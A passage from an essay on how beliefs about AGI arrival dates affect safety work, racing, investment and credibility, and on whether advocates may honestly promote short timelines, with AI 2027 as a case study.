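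effect of believing an early date = difference in the share choosing safety work ÷ difference in the share expecting early AGI

Suppose 40% of the researchers who read the early forecast expect AGI by 2032 and 17% apply for a safety project, while in the other group 30% expect AGI by then and 15% apply. Dividing the two-point difference in applications by the ten-point difference in beliefs implies that accepting the early date made the persuaded researchers 20 percentage points more likely to apply. This calculation is valid only if the texts affect applications solely by changing the expected date, which is why they must be equally frightening.

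The main obstacle is recruiting enough researchers. Reliably detecting a rise from 15% to 17% would take more than 5,000 people in each group, and Grace's 2023 survey had only 2,778 participants in total. Detecting a rise from 15% to 20% would take about 900 in each group. Reading a few paragraphs is unlikely to have that large an effect, so the experimenters would probably need something stronger, such as a day-long workshop on the evidence for one date or the other. Fellowship programmes that train new safety researchers could run a cheaper version by randomly assigning participants to study timelines before or after they pick a project.

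## Can belief in a near date make AI less safe?

Expecting advanced AI soon could reduce safety in at least four ways. It could encourage companies and countries to race, attract investment that speeds up development, damage forecasters' credibility if a predicted year passes without advanced AI, and lead people to abandon slow work or lose hope. The evidence on racing and investment comes directly from AI, though little of it isolates the effect of expecting a near date. The reception of *AI 2027* provides some evidence on credibility, but the best measurements come from tornado warnings. The evidence on fatalism is mostly an analogy with climate deadlines, plus a few anecdotes about AI.

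### Racing to be first

A company that expects superintelligence in 2060 could spend six months testing a model before building the next one, with little effect on its chance of reaching superintelligence first. But if it thinks a rival could get there next year, the same delay might let the rival get there first.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of this pressure, in which n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and µ, and each team chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity.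 When e is 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount, ε, raises its chance of winning by ε/µ, and winning instead of letting a rival win is worth s × e. But the team also adds a risk of ε to the cases in which it would have won anyway, which happen with probability 1/n. Teams keep cutting until the gain equals the cost:

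(s × e)/µ = 1/n, so s = µ/(e × n), up to a maximum of 1

Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With µ set to 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams and enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
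| 2 teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 teams, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

More teams and more enmity make disaster more likely here, as one would expect. More surprisingly, so does knowing who is ahead.

The model has no arrival date, so its connection to timelines is an inference. One possible connection is through what developers know about their own capabilities. Armstrong and colleagues remarked in 2013 that AI developers were effectively ignorant of these, because they didn't know how hard AI was or which methods would lead to it. A company that expects to build AGI within two years probably thinks it does know. In the model, if two bitter rivals both learn their own capabilities, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67%.

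A near date might also reduce µ, the importance of skill relative to risk-taking. A team that is behind would have little time to catch up through better research, so skipping tests may be its only way to win. For two bitter rivals who don't know their capabilities, halving µ from 2 to 1 raises the chance of disaster from zero to 50%. Halving their enmity as well would bring it back to zero.

### Aschenbrenner's case for a national race

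Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* (2024) used a short timeline to argue that the United States should race China to superintelligence. In its chapter *The Free World Must Prevail*, he claimed that a lead of one to three years could be as decisive as the coalition's technological advantage in the Gulf War. The coalition lost 31 tanks in that war and destroyed more than 3,000. If AI improved fast enough, a lead of a few months might be enough. He thought China could compete by building power stations faster and stealing American algorithms. He called hopes for a safety treaty "fanciful", because each side would have so much to gain by breaking it.

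Aschenbrenner wanted a lead partly for safety. A country two years ahead could stop for six months at a critical point or move much of its computing power to alignment research, while a two-month lead would be too short for either.

The race model partly supports him. When all capabilities are known, the leading team's safety level is its lead divided by enmity, so a bigger lead allows more caution. But a campaign to defeat a rival probably increases enmity. With a lead of 0.4, raising enmity from 0.5 to 1 cuts the safety level from 0.8 to 0.4. The rival may also speed up in response, in which case the lead might not grow at all.

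*Against Aschenbrenner* makes the related criticism that describing AI as a struggle for national survival helps bring about the dangerous world Aschenbrenner describes. It draws on Nathan Sears, who argued that countries failed to deal with existential threats in the twentieth century because they treated them more as matters of national security than as threats to humanity.

So far there is little sign that such talk has led China to start a national project. *AI 2027* predicted that by mid-2026 the Chinese government would have consolidated the country's AI projects and prioritized acquiring computing power. In August the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* judged that this had not yet happened, though its authors added that they were not experts on China.

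### Guardrails and staying ahead

American leaders have tied safety rules to the race with China. In September 2026, Amodei said the industry should slow down so that safety measures could catch up, and Sam Altman and Elon Musk agreed. The next day a reporter asked President Trump whether the industry should slow down or face regulation. He replied that he wanted to keep America's lead over China "because whoever wins AI wins", according to *US Must Beat China In AI Race, Regulation Can Wait* (2026).

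Later that month, Trump said he expected no moves towards guardrails at his summit with President Xi, and that China also wanted to leave things as they were (Political Wire, *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails*, 2026). By November he was more open to guardrails, provided they didn't leave the United States far behind China (Reuters, *Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails*, 2026).

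These statements are good evidence that competition affects safety policy, but weak evidence that beliefs about timelines do. Trump gave no date in any of them, and in September he said the warnings were about "things that won't happen". A president could want to stay ahead of China whether superintelligence was three or thirty years away, just as governments compete over ordinary weapons.

Others have used short timelines to argue against racing. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported in July that the AI Futures Project wanted to delay superintelligence until 2040. The group proposed slowing research, making companies more transparent and spreading power across more companies and countries. In November, when its forecasts moved to earlier dates, it called for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. Its members agree with Aschenbrenner that superintelligence could come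 soon, but are more hopeful that rivals could agree to slow down.

A near date makes a slowdown harder to arrange. In episode 50 of the AI safety podcast AXRP (2026), Eli Lifland recalled trying to write a happy ending for *AI 2027* that didn't depend on solving alignment in two or three months. He and his co-authors couldn't find a realistic way for the world to get more time. In the ending they published, the leading company slows down for a few months and its methods happen to work.

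### Could a forecast attract investors?

The commenter titotal raised a different worry under Elmore's essay against timeline discussions in April 2025. Titotal argued that an investor who came to believe AI was near, without also fearing it, would probably rush to put money into AI companies. That money would speed up development, so the forecast would help make AI arrive sooner.

Ben West, the corresponding author of a paper that Elmore may have had in mind, had worried about this before publication but replied that the fear didn't seem to have come true. In West's experience, very few people both sincerely believe that AI companies could soon be able to impose a global dictatorship and are not scared by it.

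Investors more often take "short timelines" to mean that AI companies' revenue will grow a hundredfold in five years. According to West, venture capitalists who believe this tend to fund start-ups that build products on existing models, because most of their firms are too small to invest in the leading developers. West also noticed no jump in chipmaker Nvidia's share price when the paper came out.

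A large effect might not have shown up in the share price. Nvidia was worth more than $2 trillion at the time, so an ordinary daily movement of 2% was over $40 billion. West acknowledged that the people who got in touch about the paper might not be typical. The claim that believers are nearly always frightened does not fit well with O'Donovan's survey, where belief that AGI was inevitable was associated with wanting faster development.

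Aschenbrenner's fund is a clearer case of a forecast attracting money. Lawfare reported that when he published *Situational Awareness*, he was raising an investment fund based on its thesis. The fund's size is more than $1.5 billion, according to a course page from Aalborg University. At least some investors therefore acted on a short timeline, or on the belief that other investors soon would.

It is less clear whether the fund has made AI arrive sooner. When a fund buys existing shares, the money goes to the previous owner, and the company benefits only if a higher share price makes it cheaper to raise money later. The sum is also small compared with the hundreds of billions of dollars a year that the largest technology companies spend on data centres. West suspected that the biggest investors, such as Masayoshi Son of SoftBank, would trust their own information over any published forecast.

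Elmore agreed with titotal that advocates should focus on persuading people that AI is dangerous, not that it is imminent. She thought many safety messages present a well-researched forecast and leave the audience to decide what to do about it, and an investor is likely to decide differently from a safety researcher.

### What happens when the named year passes?

A forecaster can give accurate odds and still appear to have been wrong. For example, if Kokotajlo's 27% chance of top-expert AI by 2028 were exactly right, there would be a 73% chance that it didn't arrive by then.

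A listener might think Kokotajlo's figure of 27% and a sceptic's figure of 2% are equally likely to be right. If the event doesn't happen, the listener's confidence in Kokotajlo should fall from 50% to 43% (0.73/(0.73 + 0.98)). If the listener wrongly thought Kokotajlo had said 90%, it should fall to 9% (0.10/(0.10 + 0.98)), and most of that drop would come from misunderstanding the forecast.

*AI 2027* shows how easily such a misunderstanding can arise. Lifland told AXRP that it had received much more attention than he expected, most of it positive, and that some people who disagreed with it still thought it worth reading. He believed it had made many readers more inclined to think that AI could come quickly, and had given newcomers to AI safety a clearer picture of the danger. But the title helped focus attention on a single year. In November 2025, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025)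 added a note to *AI 2027* explaining that 2027 had been their most likely year, not their median.

The note didn't prevent confusion. In January 2026, the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* reported that Kokotajlo had "rolled back his timeline for AI doom". eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time* described the authors as "backpedaling". The AI Futures Project complained that several news outlets had also mistaken Lifland's forecast, the default on its website, for Kokotajlo's.

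The story of a delay was partly true. Kokotajlo's median had moved later, and Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace. In July they raised the estimate to about 75%.

The forecasts then moved sharply the other way. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published on 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all predicted that AI able to replace a company's human researchers would probably arrive in 2027. They gave a 35–65% chance that AI that beats top experts at virtually all tasks would arrive before 2028.

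Lifland and colleagues changed their forecasts mainly because METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, with perhaps 80% of the acceleration due to AI. From this they calculated that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, which put the speed-up five months ahead of *AI 2027*. In August, even their most aggressive model had put the chance of such a large speed-up by November at less than 4%. METR's range for Anthropic's overall pace was wide, from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate, so the forecasts could change again.

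Nine days later, *'I was seriously wrong'* (Croxton, 2026), published in the defence publication Defense One, reported that experts thought superintelligent AI might arrive as soon as the following year. Within ten months, news coverage had gone from reporting a delay to reporting that such AI might be a year away, so it was too early to write the authors off in January.

The authors could still be embarrassed in 2027, since they give a 35–65% chance that the year will end without AI that beats top experts. Their forecast also assumes that nobody deliberately slows development by much. If companies or governments do slow down, as the authors urge, such AI might not arrive in 2027 because people listened, but most of the public would see no difference between that and a false alarm.

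Anthropic's prediction of very powerful AI by early 2027 can be tested in a similar way. Before the November evidence, a writer at Redwood Research expected the prediction to be clearly false by the middle of that year. If both predictions fail, people may blame everyone who warned about AI, including those who never named a year. A commenter on *How I hope the EA community will respond to the AI bubble* expects the effective altruism community to lose some credibility for overestimating how near AGI is, but thinks the community's work would be justified even if there were only a 10% chance of current methods leading to AGI.

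Critical headlines don't show how much trust the authors have lost, if any. Axios previewed their next essay six months after the January stories, so at least some journalists still took the authors seriously.

### Evidence from tornado warnings

Researchers have measured the effects of false alarms much more thoroughly for tornadoes, where roughly three-quarters of American warnings are false. In 2009 the economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter found that tornadoes killed and injured more people in places with more recent false alarms. An increase of one standard deviation in the local false-alarm rate was associated with 12–29% more deaths.

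A later study, published in 2019 by JungKyu Rhys Lim, Brooke Fisher Liu and Michael Egnoto, found little harm from false alarms. In surveys of 4,162 people in the south-eastern United States, a county's actual false-alarm rate did not predict whether people said they took shelter, and residents tended to think the warnings were more accurate than they were. Simmons and Sutter's evidence is more relevant because it uses deaths rather than self-reported behaviour. But places with many false alarms may differ in other ways that make tornadoes deadlier there.

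A 2015 experiment by Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn suggests how forecasters can limit the damage from false alarms. Participants decided on each of a series of simulated nights whether to salt a town's roads against ice. Slightly reducing false alarms did not significantly affect whether they followed the advice they received. Giving them the probability of freezing made them more likely to follow the advice and improved their decisions. A safety researcher who says "27% by 2028" might likewise keep more trust than one who says "2028", provided the audience remembers the percentage.

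A missed AGI date could damage trust more than a false tornado warning does. Sheltering from a tornado takes perhaps an hour, while someone who changes career because of a forecast may give up years. People in the south-eastern United States also know that tornadoes are real, whereas many people doubt that AGI will ever exist. The tornado research is some evidence that one missed year wouldn't destroy the field's credibility, but we can't use it to estimate how much credibility the field would lose.

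### Abandoned training and lost hope

If AI arrives in 2040, the safety field will need researchers, organisations and laws that take a decade to develop. People who plan only for 2028 may never start developing them.

The evidence that this is happening is anecdotal. Elmore has met several people seeking career advice who assumed that short timelines ruled out a doctorate. Some supporters of a pause also told her that protests and local organising took too long, and that campaigners should try to go viral on social media instead.

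Benjamin Todd replied to Elmore that investing in skills, an organisation or a movement can increase a person's leverage about tenfold. At that rate, the investment is worthwhile if it has more than a one in ten chance of being ready in time. This calculation leaves out the good the person could have done in the meantime and any extra value of early work, both of which would raise the threshold. Skipping a doctorate can also add to safety work if the person starts useful research four years sooner. We can't say whether the field lost anything without knowing what people did instead of training.

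Burnout is even harder to connect to timelines. A researcher who works every weekend because they expect AGI in 2028 might become exhausted from the long hours or from believing that most people will die. That belief could be just as exhausting for someone who expects AGI in 2045.

People who believe that disaster is near and unavoidable may also stop trying to prevent it. Elmore finds that timelines can frighten newcomers without helping them act. Trevor Levin replies that forecasts only sometimes cause panic, and that specific ones might help people who feel AI is "vaguely inevitable" and that nothing can be done. He also points out that the published models sometimes give later dates than people at AI companies and Bay Area parties do.

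Climate researchers have had a similar debate. After the United Nations' climate panel reported on 1.5°C of warming in 2018, campaigners and politicians began to say the world had twelve years left to act. Shinichiro Asayama and colleagues argued in *Why Setting a Climate Deadline Is Dangerous* (2019) that a fixed deadline could damage trust in climate science once the date passed, and could leave people disillusioned or willing to accept extreme measures.

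Asayama and colleagues warned of political consequences but did not measure them. Millions of people joined climate strikes later that year, so talk of a deadline didn't paralyse everyone. But people who had lost hope would probably have stayed at home, so a count of protesters would miss them.

The comparison with climate change is weakest on whether it can be too late to act. Each fraction of a degree of warming does further damage, so cutting emissions is still worthwhile after any deadline. AI may have a point of no return, since a safety method finished after an AI takeover would be useless. An advocate who says it is never too late to act could therefore be wrong about AI. But nobody knows which year the point of no return would fall in, so a person who has missed one predicted date still has reason to keep working.

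## Is it legitimate to promote short timelines in order to get more safety work?

Promoting short timelines is legitimate when speakers believe the forecast, give the odds along with the date, and leave listeners able to judge the evidence. It is not legitimate to give an earlier date than one believes, even to prevent a catastrophe. Many real cases are harder to judge, because people can mislead an audience using only true statements.

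### Four ways to promote an early date

Imagine a safety researcher who gives AGI a 20% chance of arriving by 2030 and a 50% chance by 2035. To get more people working on safety, the researcher could:

- report this forecast as it stands
- tell a vivid story in which AGI arrives in 2029
- claim to expect AGI by 2029
- try to make people feel that time is running out, without giving any evidence

In *Manipulation in Politics*, Noggle (2021) describes manipulation as a way of getting people to do something they weren't initially inclined to do. Honest argument can do that too, so philosophers have tried to work out what sets manipulation apart. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), most of their answers fall into three groups.

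Some philosophers think manipulation bypasses reason, often because the target doesn't notice the influence. Others think it is a kind of trickery, in which the manipulator tries to give someone a false belief, an emotion that doesn't suit the situation, or an exaggerated sense of what matters. A third group thinks it is pressure that falls short of force, such as nagging or threatening to end a friendship.

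None of these accounts fits every case. Nagging, for example, is neither hidden nor deceptive. But we can find most of the same faults by asking whether the speaker could openly admit the method and whether listeners can still weigh the evidence for themselves.

| What the researcher does | Could they admit it openly? | Can listeners weigh the evidence? |
|---|---|---|
| Reports the forecast | Yes | Yes |
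| Tells a story set in 2029 | Yes | Yes, if they also see the odds |
| Claims to expect AGI by 2029 | No | No, because the claim is false |
| Stirs urgency without evidence | Sometimes | Only if they already know the evidence |

The false claim fails most clearly. "I said 2029 because 2035 wouldn't have made you act" is an admission that would undo the effect.

Even an honest report can mislead through its wording. The encyclopedia cites evidence that patients are more likely to choose an operation when told that 90% of patients survive than when told that 10% die. Similarly, a 20% chance of AGI by 2030 may sound more urgent than an 80% chance that it won't arrive by then.

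A forecaster might reply that they have to choose some wording. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers a similar defence with the example of a crowded subway car, where passengers can't avoid bumping into each other. That doesn't excuse a man who deliberately bumps a rival out of the door to make him late for a job interview. The forecaster can avoid the problem by giving both figures.

Trying to make people feel urgency is sometimes acceptable. Graphic pictures of the harm done by smoking don't seem obviously manipulative, even when viewers learn nothing new from them. In Ord's volcano example, a film of an eruption might bring the unworried mayor's feelings into line with a probability the mayor already accepts. The same film would be manipulative if someone used it to make a 1% chance feel like a near certainty.

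The political theorist Keith Dowding says persuaders shouldn't appeal to emotions they don't share or reasons they don't accept. This is a useful test, and a researcher who is calm about the next five years fails it by giving a speech full of dread. But sincerity isn't enough, because a frightened speaker can still frighten people more than the evidence warrants.

### Why high stakes can justify an early warning

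The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that the worse a mistake would be, the stronger the evidence scientists need before making a claim. For example, they should be more certain before declaring that a drug contains no lethal dose of a toxin than before declaring that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

A simple rule shows how this applies to AI. If preparing costs C and would prevent a loss of L, it is worthwhile when the probability of the danger, p, is high enough:

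p > C/L

If a loss would be 20 times the cost of preparing for it, preparation is worthwhile at any probability above 5%. A forecaster who waited to be 95% sure before warning anyone would wait far too long. Ord similarly argues that scientists usually stay silent until their evidence reaches conventional statistical significance, but that policymakers facing such high stakes need to hear about partial evidence.

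Silence can also mislead. If experts who privately give AGI a 20% chance within five years say nothing, the public may conclude that they see no danger. The philosopher Marcia Baron describes manipulativeness as a vice of trying too hard to influence people, and the opposite vice as failing to offer useful advice or to stop a drunk guest from driving home. A researcher who hides an alarming forecast to look respectable makes the second mistake.

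People also have to make decisions before the evidence is complete. The commenter titotal, a physicist, strongly criticised the forecasting model behind *AI 2027* and the idea of basing life decisions on it. Mowshowitz replied in *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts* that people can't wait to make those decisions until a forecast meets the standards of physics. He thinks people will decide better if forecasters share their probabilities and reasons.

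### Why high stakes don't justify exaggeration

Rudner's argument is about how much evidence people need before they accept a claim, and it doesn't justify changing the evidence. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that scientists could avoid deciding whether to accept a claim by reporting probabilities and letting others decide what to do. Rudner had anticipated this reply, arguing that someone still has to decide whether the evidence is good enough to support a probability such as 20%, and that this decision can also depend on how bad it would be to be wrong.

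Heather Douglas's 2009 book *Science, Policy, and the Value-Free Ideal* argues that values can help scientists decide how much evidence is enough, but can't take the place of evidence. By that standard, a forecaster can publish a shaky estimate of 20% because a late warning could be disastrous, but can't raise the estimate to 60% for the same reason.

The rule above also gives people less reason to exaggerate. If a 5% chance is enough to justify preparing, someone whose honest estimate is 20% can make the case without inflating it. Listeners who remain unconvinced may doubt that the loss would be so large or that the preparation would work, and claiming a nearer date would not address either doubt.

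Exaggerating how soon AGI will arrive can even reduce the value of the safety work done by people who believe the claim. Suppose a student can choose between a quick project worth 1 unit and a five-year project worth 2 units if it is finished before AGI arrives and nothing otherwise. If the actual chance of AGI within five years is 20%, the longer project has an expected value of 1.6 units. If an advocate persuades the student that the chance is 60%, the longer project appears to be worth only 0.8 units, so the student picks the quick project and gives up 0.6 units of expected value.

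Another objection doesn't depend on consequences. A philosopher on AskPhilosophers describes the Kantian view that people have a right to the information they need to form reasoned opinions on public matters. Someone who exaggerates a forecast denies listeners the chance to form such opinions and uses their reasoning as a tool. This would be wrong even if the listeners went on to do excellent safety work.

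The climate scientist Stephen Schneider described the conflict in a 1989 interview as a "double ethical bind". Scientists ought to tell the whole truth, including their doubts, but they also want to prevent harm. To get public attention, they feel pressure to offer frightening scenarios and say little about uncertainty. Schneider said each scientist had to find a balance between being effective and being honest, and added, "I hope that means being both." His critics often left out that last sentence. He later advised scientists to use metaphors that convey both urgency and uncertainty, and to support them with longer, more detailed work.

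Most philosophers accept that manipulation is sometimes justified. In the encyclopedia's example, an FBI interrogator manipulates a captured terrorist into revealing where a bomb is hidden. An advocate who expects AI to kill everyone might think their own manipulation is justified for the same reason.

But the interrogator knows that the bomb exists and is manipulating the person who planted it, whereas the advocate is uncertain about the danger and would be deceiving people who have done nothing wrong. The advocate can also make honest arguments, and experiments give little reason to think that a nearer date would persuade many more people. If the lie were discovered, it could make the public less willing to believe later warnings, even accurate ones.

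### The choice of year in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* is a good test case for when vivid storytelling becomes misleading. Work on the first draft began in January 2024, when Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2027. According to the AI Futures Project, his median moved to 2028 in February 2025, two months before publication. Lifland's median was 2031 at publication.

Under Ord's *Broad Timelines*, one commenter asked why *AI 2027* wasn't set in 2029 or 2030 instead. The commenter found it somewhat dishonest to choose 2027 even if it was the single most likely year, and feared that the public would dismiss the authors if the year passed uneventfully. Another critic thought the authors had sacrificed their credibility with the title in order to pose as prophets. Titotal was more concerned that the research looked more rigorous than it was, and suspected that the scenario had spread so widely because it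 combined this apparent rigour with a gripping story.

One of the co-authors replied to the commenter that any year between roughly the 15th and 85th percentiles of a forecast is a fair choice if the authors are open about it. The co-author added that moving a nearly finished story to 2028 would have taken a lot of work. The scenario was also meant to represent Kokotajlo's view, because the team thought giving one person the final say was better than writing by committee. The co-author admitted that it would have been reasonable to push for a date between the team members' forecasts.

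The authors did want the story to affect people, and have said so openly. Lifland told AXRP that a scenario feels more real and pressing than an abstract argument, and that it gives critics something specific to dispute. He also hoped it would help people who agreed with it set priorities.

A story can be dramatic without being exaggerated. Lifland pointed out that if a very strange event has a 3% chance of happening each month, a writer who always picks the most likely outcome will never include it. Yet over two years, it has a 52% chance of happening at least once (1 − 0.97²⁴). But each added detail makes the whole story less likely. Lifland recalled giving perhaps a 10% or 20% chance to the particular goals the AI develops in the scenario. He and his co-authors wrote two endings partly because they worried that a single ending would make them look too confident.

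Whether Kokotajlo and colleagues disclosed enough about the date depends on what a reader saw. On the main page, they called the scenario their "best guess" and said their goal was "predictive accuracy". In the first footnote, they explained that their medians were somewhat later and that the story showed "something like our mode". *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts* quotes this footnote. A PDF version included the warning that "much of this is guesswork".

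Scott Alexander, the blogger who rewrote the scenario to make it more engaging, was much more direct in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, which he subtitled "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated". He wrote that Kokotajlo's median had moved to 2028 and that other team members had later ones. They had kept 2027 because Kokotajlo still considered it the most likely year and because "it would be annoying to change". Alexander suggested reading the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning events had about a 20% chance of moving at least that quickly. This puts 2027 within his range, but near the early end.

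Someone who read only the main page and skipped the footnotes would have gotten a different impression. They would have seen a year in the title and "best guess" below it. Further down, a passage about AI overtaking humans during 2027 called this "roughly our median guess". The passage seems to be about how fast AI would improve once the process began, but a reader could easily think it is about the date. The AI Futures Project has since acknowledged that it didn't report its old medians very prominently.

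Kokotajlo has said that his first choice for the title was "What 2027 Looks Like" and his third was "What Superintelligence Looks Like". In hindsight, he thinks only the third would have been better than the title they used. One defender of the title doubted that any alternative would have attracted as much attention. That may be true, but attention is the kind of benefit that tempts people to leave out their doubts.

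The AI 2027 team didn't lie about their forecast. They considered 2027 a likely year, disclosed that their medians were later, and added a clearer note when people misunderstood. Their mistake was to put essential information where many readers would miss it. Baron argues that wanting to influence someone while being reckless about the method can be manipulation, even without a plan to deceive. Lifland says the date got more attention than the team expected, which counts against recklessness. Still, it is easy to foresee that people will treat a year in a title as a prediction.

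Later events can't show whether the choice was honest. Patel (*AI researchers debate what we should do next*, November 2026) reported that Kokotajlo expected superintelligence in 2027. If it arrives then, the story's date will look impressive, but the authors should still have put their medians beside the title in 2025.

### Who benefits when people expect AI soon?

A company that says AGI is near may more easily attract investors, recruits and government support. Safety groups can gain too, because donors and journalists pay more attention to an urgent problem. After *AI 2027* came out, nearly a million people visited its website within a few weeks, and team members gave talks at Harvard and OpenAI.

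Some of the interests around *AI 2027* were financial. Alexander's announcement listed Jonas Vollmer, who worked at Macroscopic Ventures, as a member of the team. The fund was an early investor in Anthropic, then worth $60 billion. Alexander presented the investment as a sign of good forecasting, but it was also a reason for readers to be careful, since the fund could profit if more people came to expect powerful AI soon. The scenario's introduction mentioned that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all predicted AGI within five years, but not that their companies could benefit from that belief.

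A forecast isn't wrong just because the forecaster benefits from it. Kokotajlo was prepared to lose most of his family's wealth to keep his freedom to criticise OpenAI, which is hard to explain as profit-seeking. People can also benefit from forecasting later dates. A company that opposes regulation may want politicians to think the danger is remote, and an academic with a ten-year grant may prefer to believe there is time to finish the work.

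A claim that AGI is near is weaker evidence if the speaker would probably have made it even if it weren't true. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 30% chance that a company has strong internal evidence for AGI within three years. If the company would announce a near date 90% of the time with such evidence and 60% of the time without it, an announcement should raise the listener's estimate only to 39% (0.27/(0.27 + 0.42)). If the company would announce a near date only 10% of the time without the evidence, the estimate should rise to 79% (0.27/(0.27 + 0.07)).

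Companies and campaigners that stand to gain from a forecast can make it more useful by disclosing their interests and publishing evidence that outsiders can check. A safety group that asks for donations because it expects AGI in three years, for example, should explain how it reached that estimate and whether its plans would change if the estimate were ten years.

### Managers and their staff

A manager has more power over listeners than a public speaker does. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King, who wrote an influential book on informed consent, give the example of a doctor who makes clear they will be upset if a patient refuses a drug. The patient isn't convinced the drug is the best choice, but takes it to stay on good terms with the doctor. Faden and her co-authors count this as manipulation, even though the doctor hasn't lied.

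Something similar could happen if the head of a safety team tells staff that AGI will arrive in 2028 and that anyone who understands this will work at weekends. The manager may sincerely believe the date, but employees who doubt it might keep quiet because they want a promotion or fear their colleagues will think they don't care about the danger. They would then be working long hours more because of the manager's power than because of the strength of the evidence.

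Managers are entitled to set priorities and deadlines even when staff disagree about AGI. They can give a reason that staff can check, such as "We need this monitoring system by March because the next model comes out in April." They can also say, "I'm planning for 2028, though I think it's more likely to be later." Setting priorities this way is legitimate as long as employees can disagree about the date without suffering for it.

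### Choosing a date for motivation

People can also mislead themselves. A researcher whose evidence points to 2035 may work harder when imagining a deadline of 2029, and start to repeat the earlier date as if it were a forecast. This might lead them to drop a valuable six-year project, just as an advocate's exaggeration might.

A better approach is to keep the planning date separate from the forecast. Hobbhahn's plan for 2027 did this, because he only had to find that date plausible, not the most likely. A researcher can likewise decide to have a first version ready by 2029 while still giving AGI only a 20% chance of arriving by 2030.

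The distinction matters more when other people defer to the researcher. If a respected scientist adopts 2029 for motivation and ten colleagues move their forecasts towards it, the date will seem to have much more support than it has. Greenblatt tries to limit this problem by usually stating probabilities close to what he believed before adjusting for other experts' views, so people are less likely to count the same opinion several times. Forecasters who do this should say so, because the figure they publish may differ a little from the one they would act on.

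### Honest ways to state a timeline

A reader asked Ord how to answer friends who want to know when very advanced AI will arrive, since a single year is misleading and a probability distribution is hard to explain. Ord suggested saying that leading forecasters expect it by 2040 but think it could come before 2030. The reader thought this would suit policymakers better than friends.

Ord's sentence gives a range in plain words, but it makes forecasters sound more united than they are. The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel gave a median of 2050 for AGI, even assuming it happens this century. A longer but more accurate version would be, "Some leading forecasters think it will probably happen by the early 2030s, but others expect it around 2050, and nobody can rule out the next few years."

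Another commenter proposed giving the three dates by which the forecaster thinks there is a 25%, 50% and 75% chance. American universities publish admissions test scores in a similar way, and applicants seem to understand them. The reader who asked the question thought three numbers would confuse more than 90% of people. A speaker can put the three dates in a written handout and use the plain sentence in conversation.

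Listeners also need to know what the forecast assumes. In August 2026, the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* acknowledged that earlier forecasts hadn't made clear whether they allowed for governments slowing AI down. Some members of the team had been assuming no slowdown, while the supporting material implied that the forecasts allowed for one. Speakers who cite a date that assumes no slowdown should say so, especially when they are campaigning for a slowdown.

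Forecasters should also publicise their changes of mind in both directions, because a group that announced only moves to earlier dates could mislead people without publishing any false numbers. The AI Futures Project reported moves to later dates and then, in April 2026, moves to earlier ones.

Elmore would put much less emphasis on dates, partly because they lead people to argue about the forecast instead of facing the danger. Once people accept a risk of about 5%, she doesn't think the exact level of risk or urgency matters much, and she thinks they need to hear how to handle it. Levin sees more value in forecasts because he thinks well-supported ones have drawn attention to AI from people in government who would otherwise have focused on other problems.

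A conversation between Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, a forecaster known for longer timelines, gives Elmore's view some support. Patel reports that Erdil gave about a 20% chance to AI surpassing every human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo put it above 50%. They agreed that either figure was high enough for society to need a serious plan, and that the United States should stop antagonising China if a global treaty will be necessary. Someone could present that case to a politician without settling whose forecast is right.

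Campaigners who don't give a date still have a duty to be honest about timelines. In one online exchange, a writer on AI risk claimed to have said only "I don't know" about timelines, and a critic replied that the writer's work had implied a median of 2028–2030. A campaigner who keeps saying that time is almost up implies a short timeline without giving a date. Elmore's approach also requires honesty about her proposed remedy, including its drawbacks and the chance that it will fail, and she leads an organisation that campaigns for that remedy.

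An advocate could tell a legislator, "I think there's a one in five chance of AGI by 2030, and it could easily take much longer. This bill would require companies to test for the dangers I'm most worried about, and here is what it would cost." The legislator can then judge the forecast and the bill separately.
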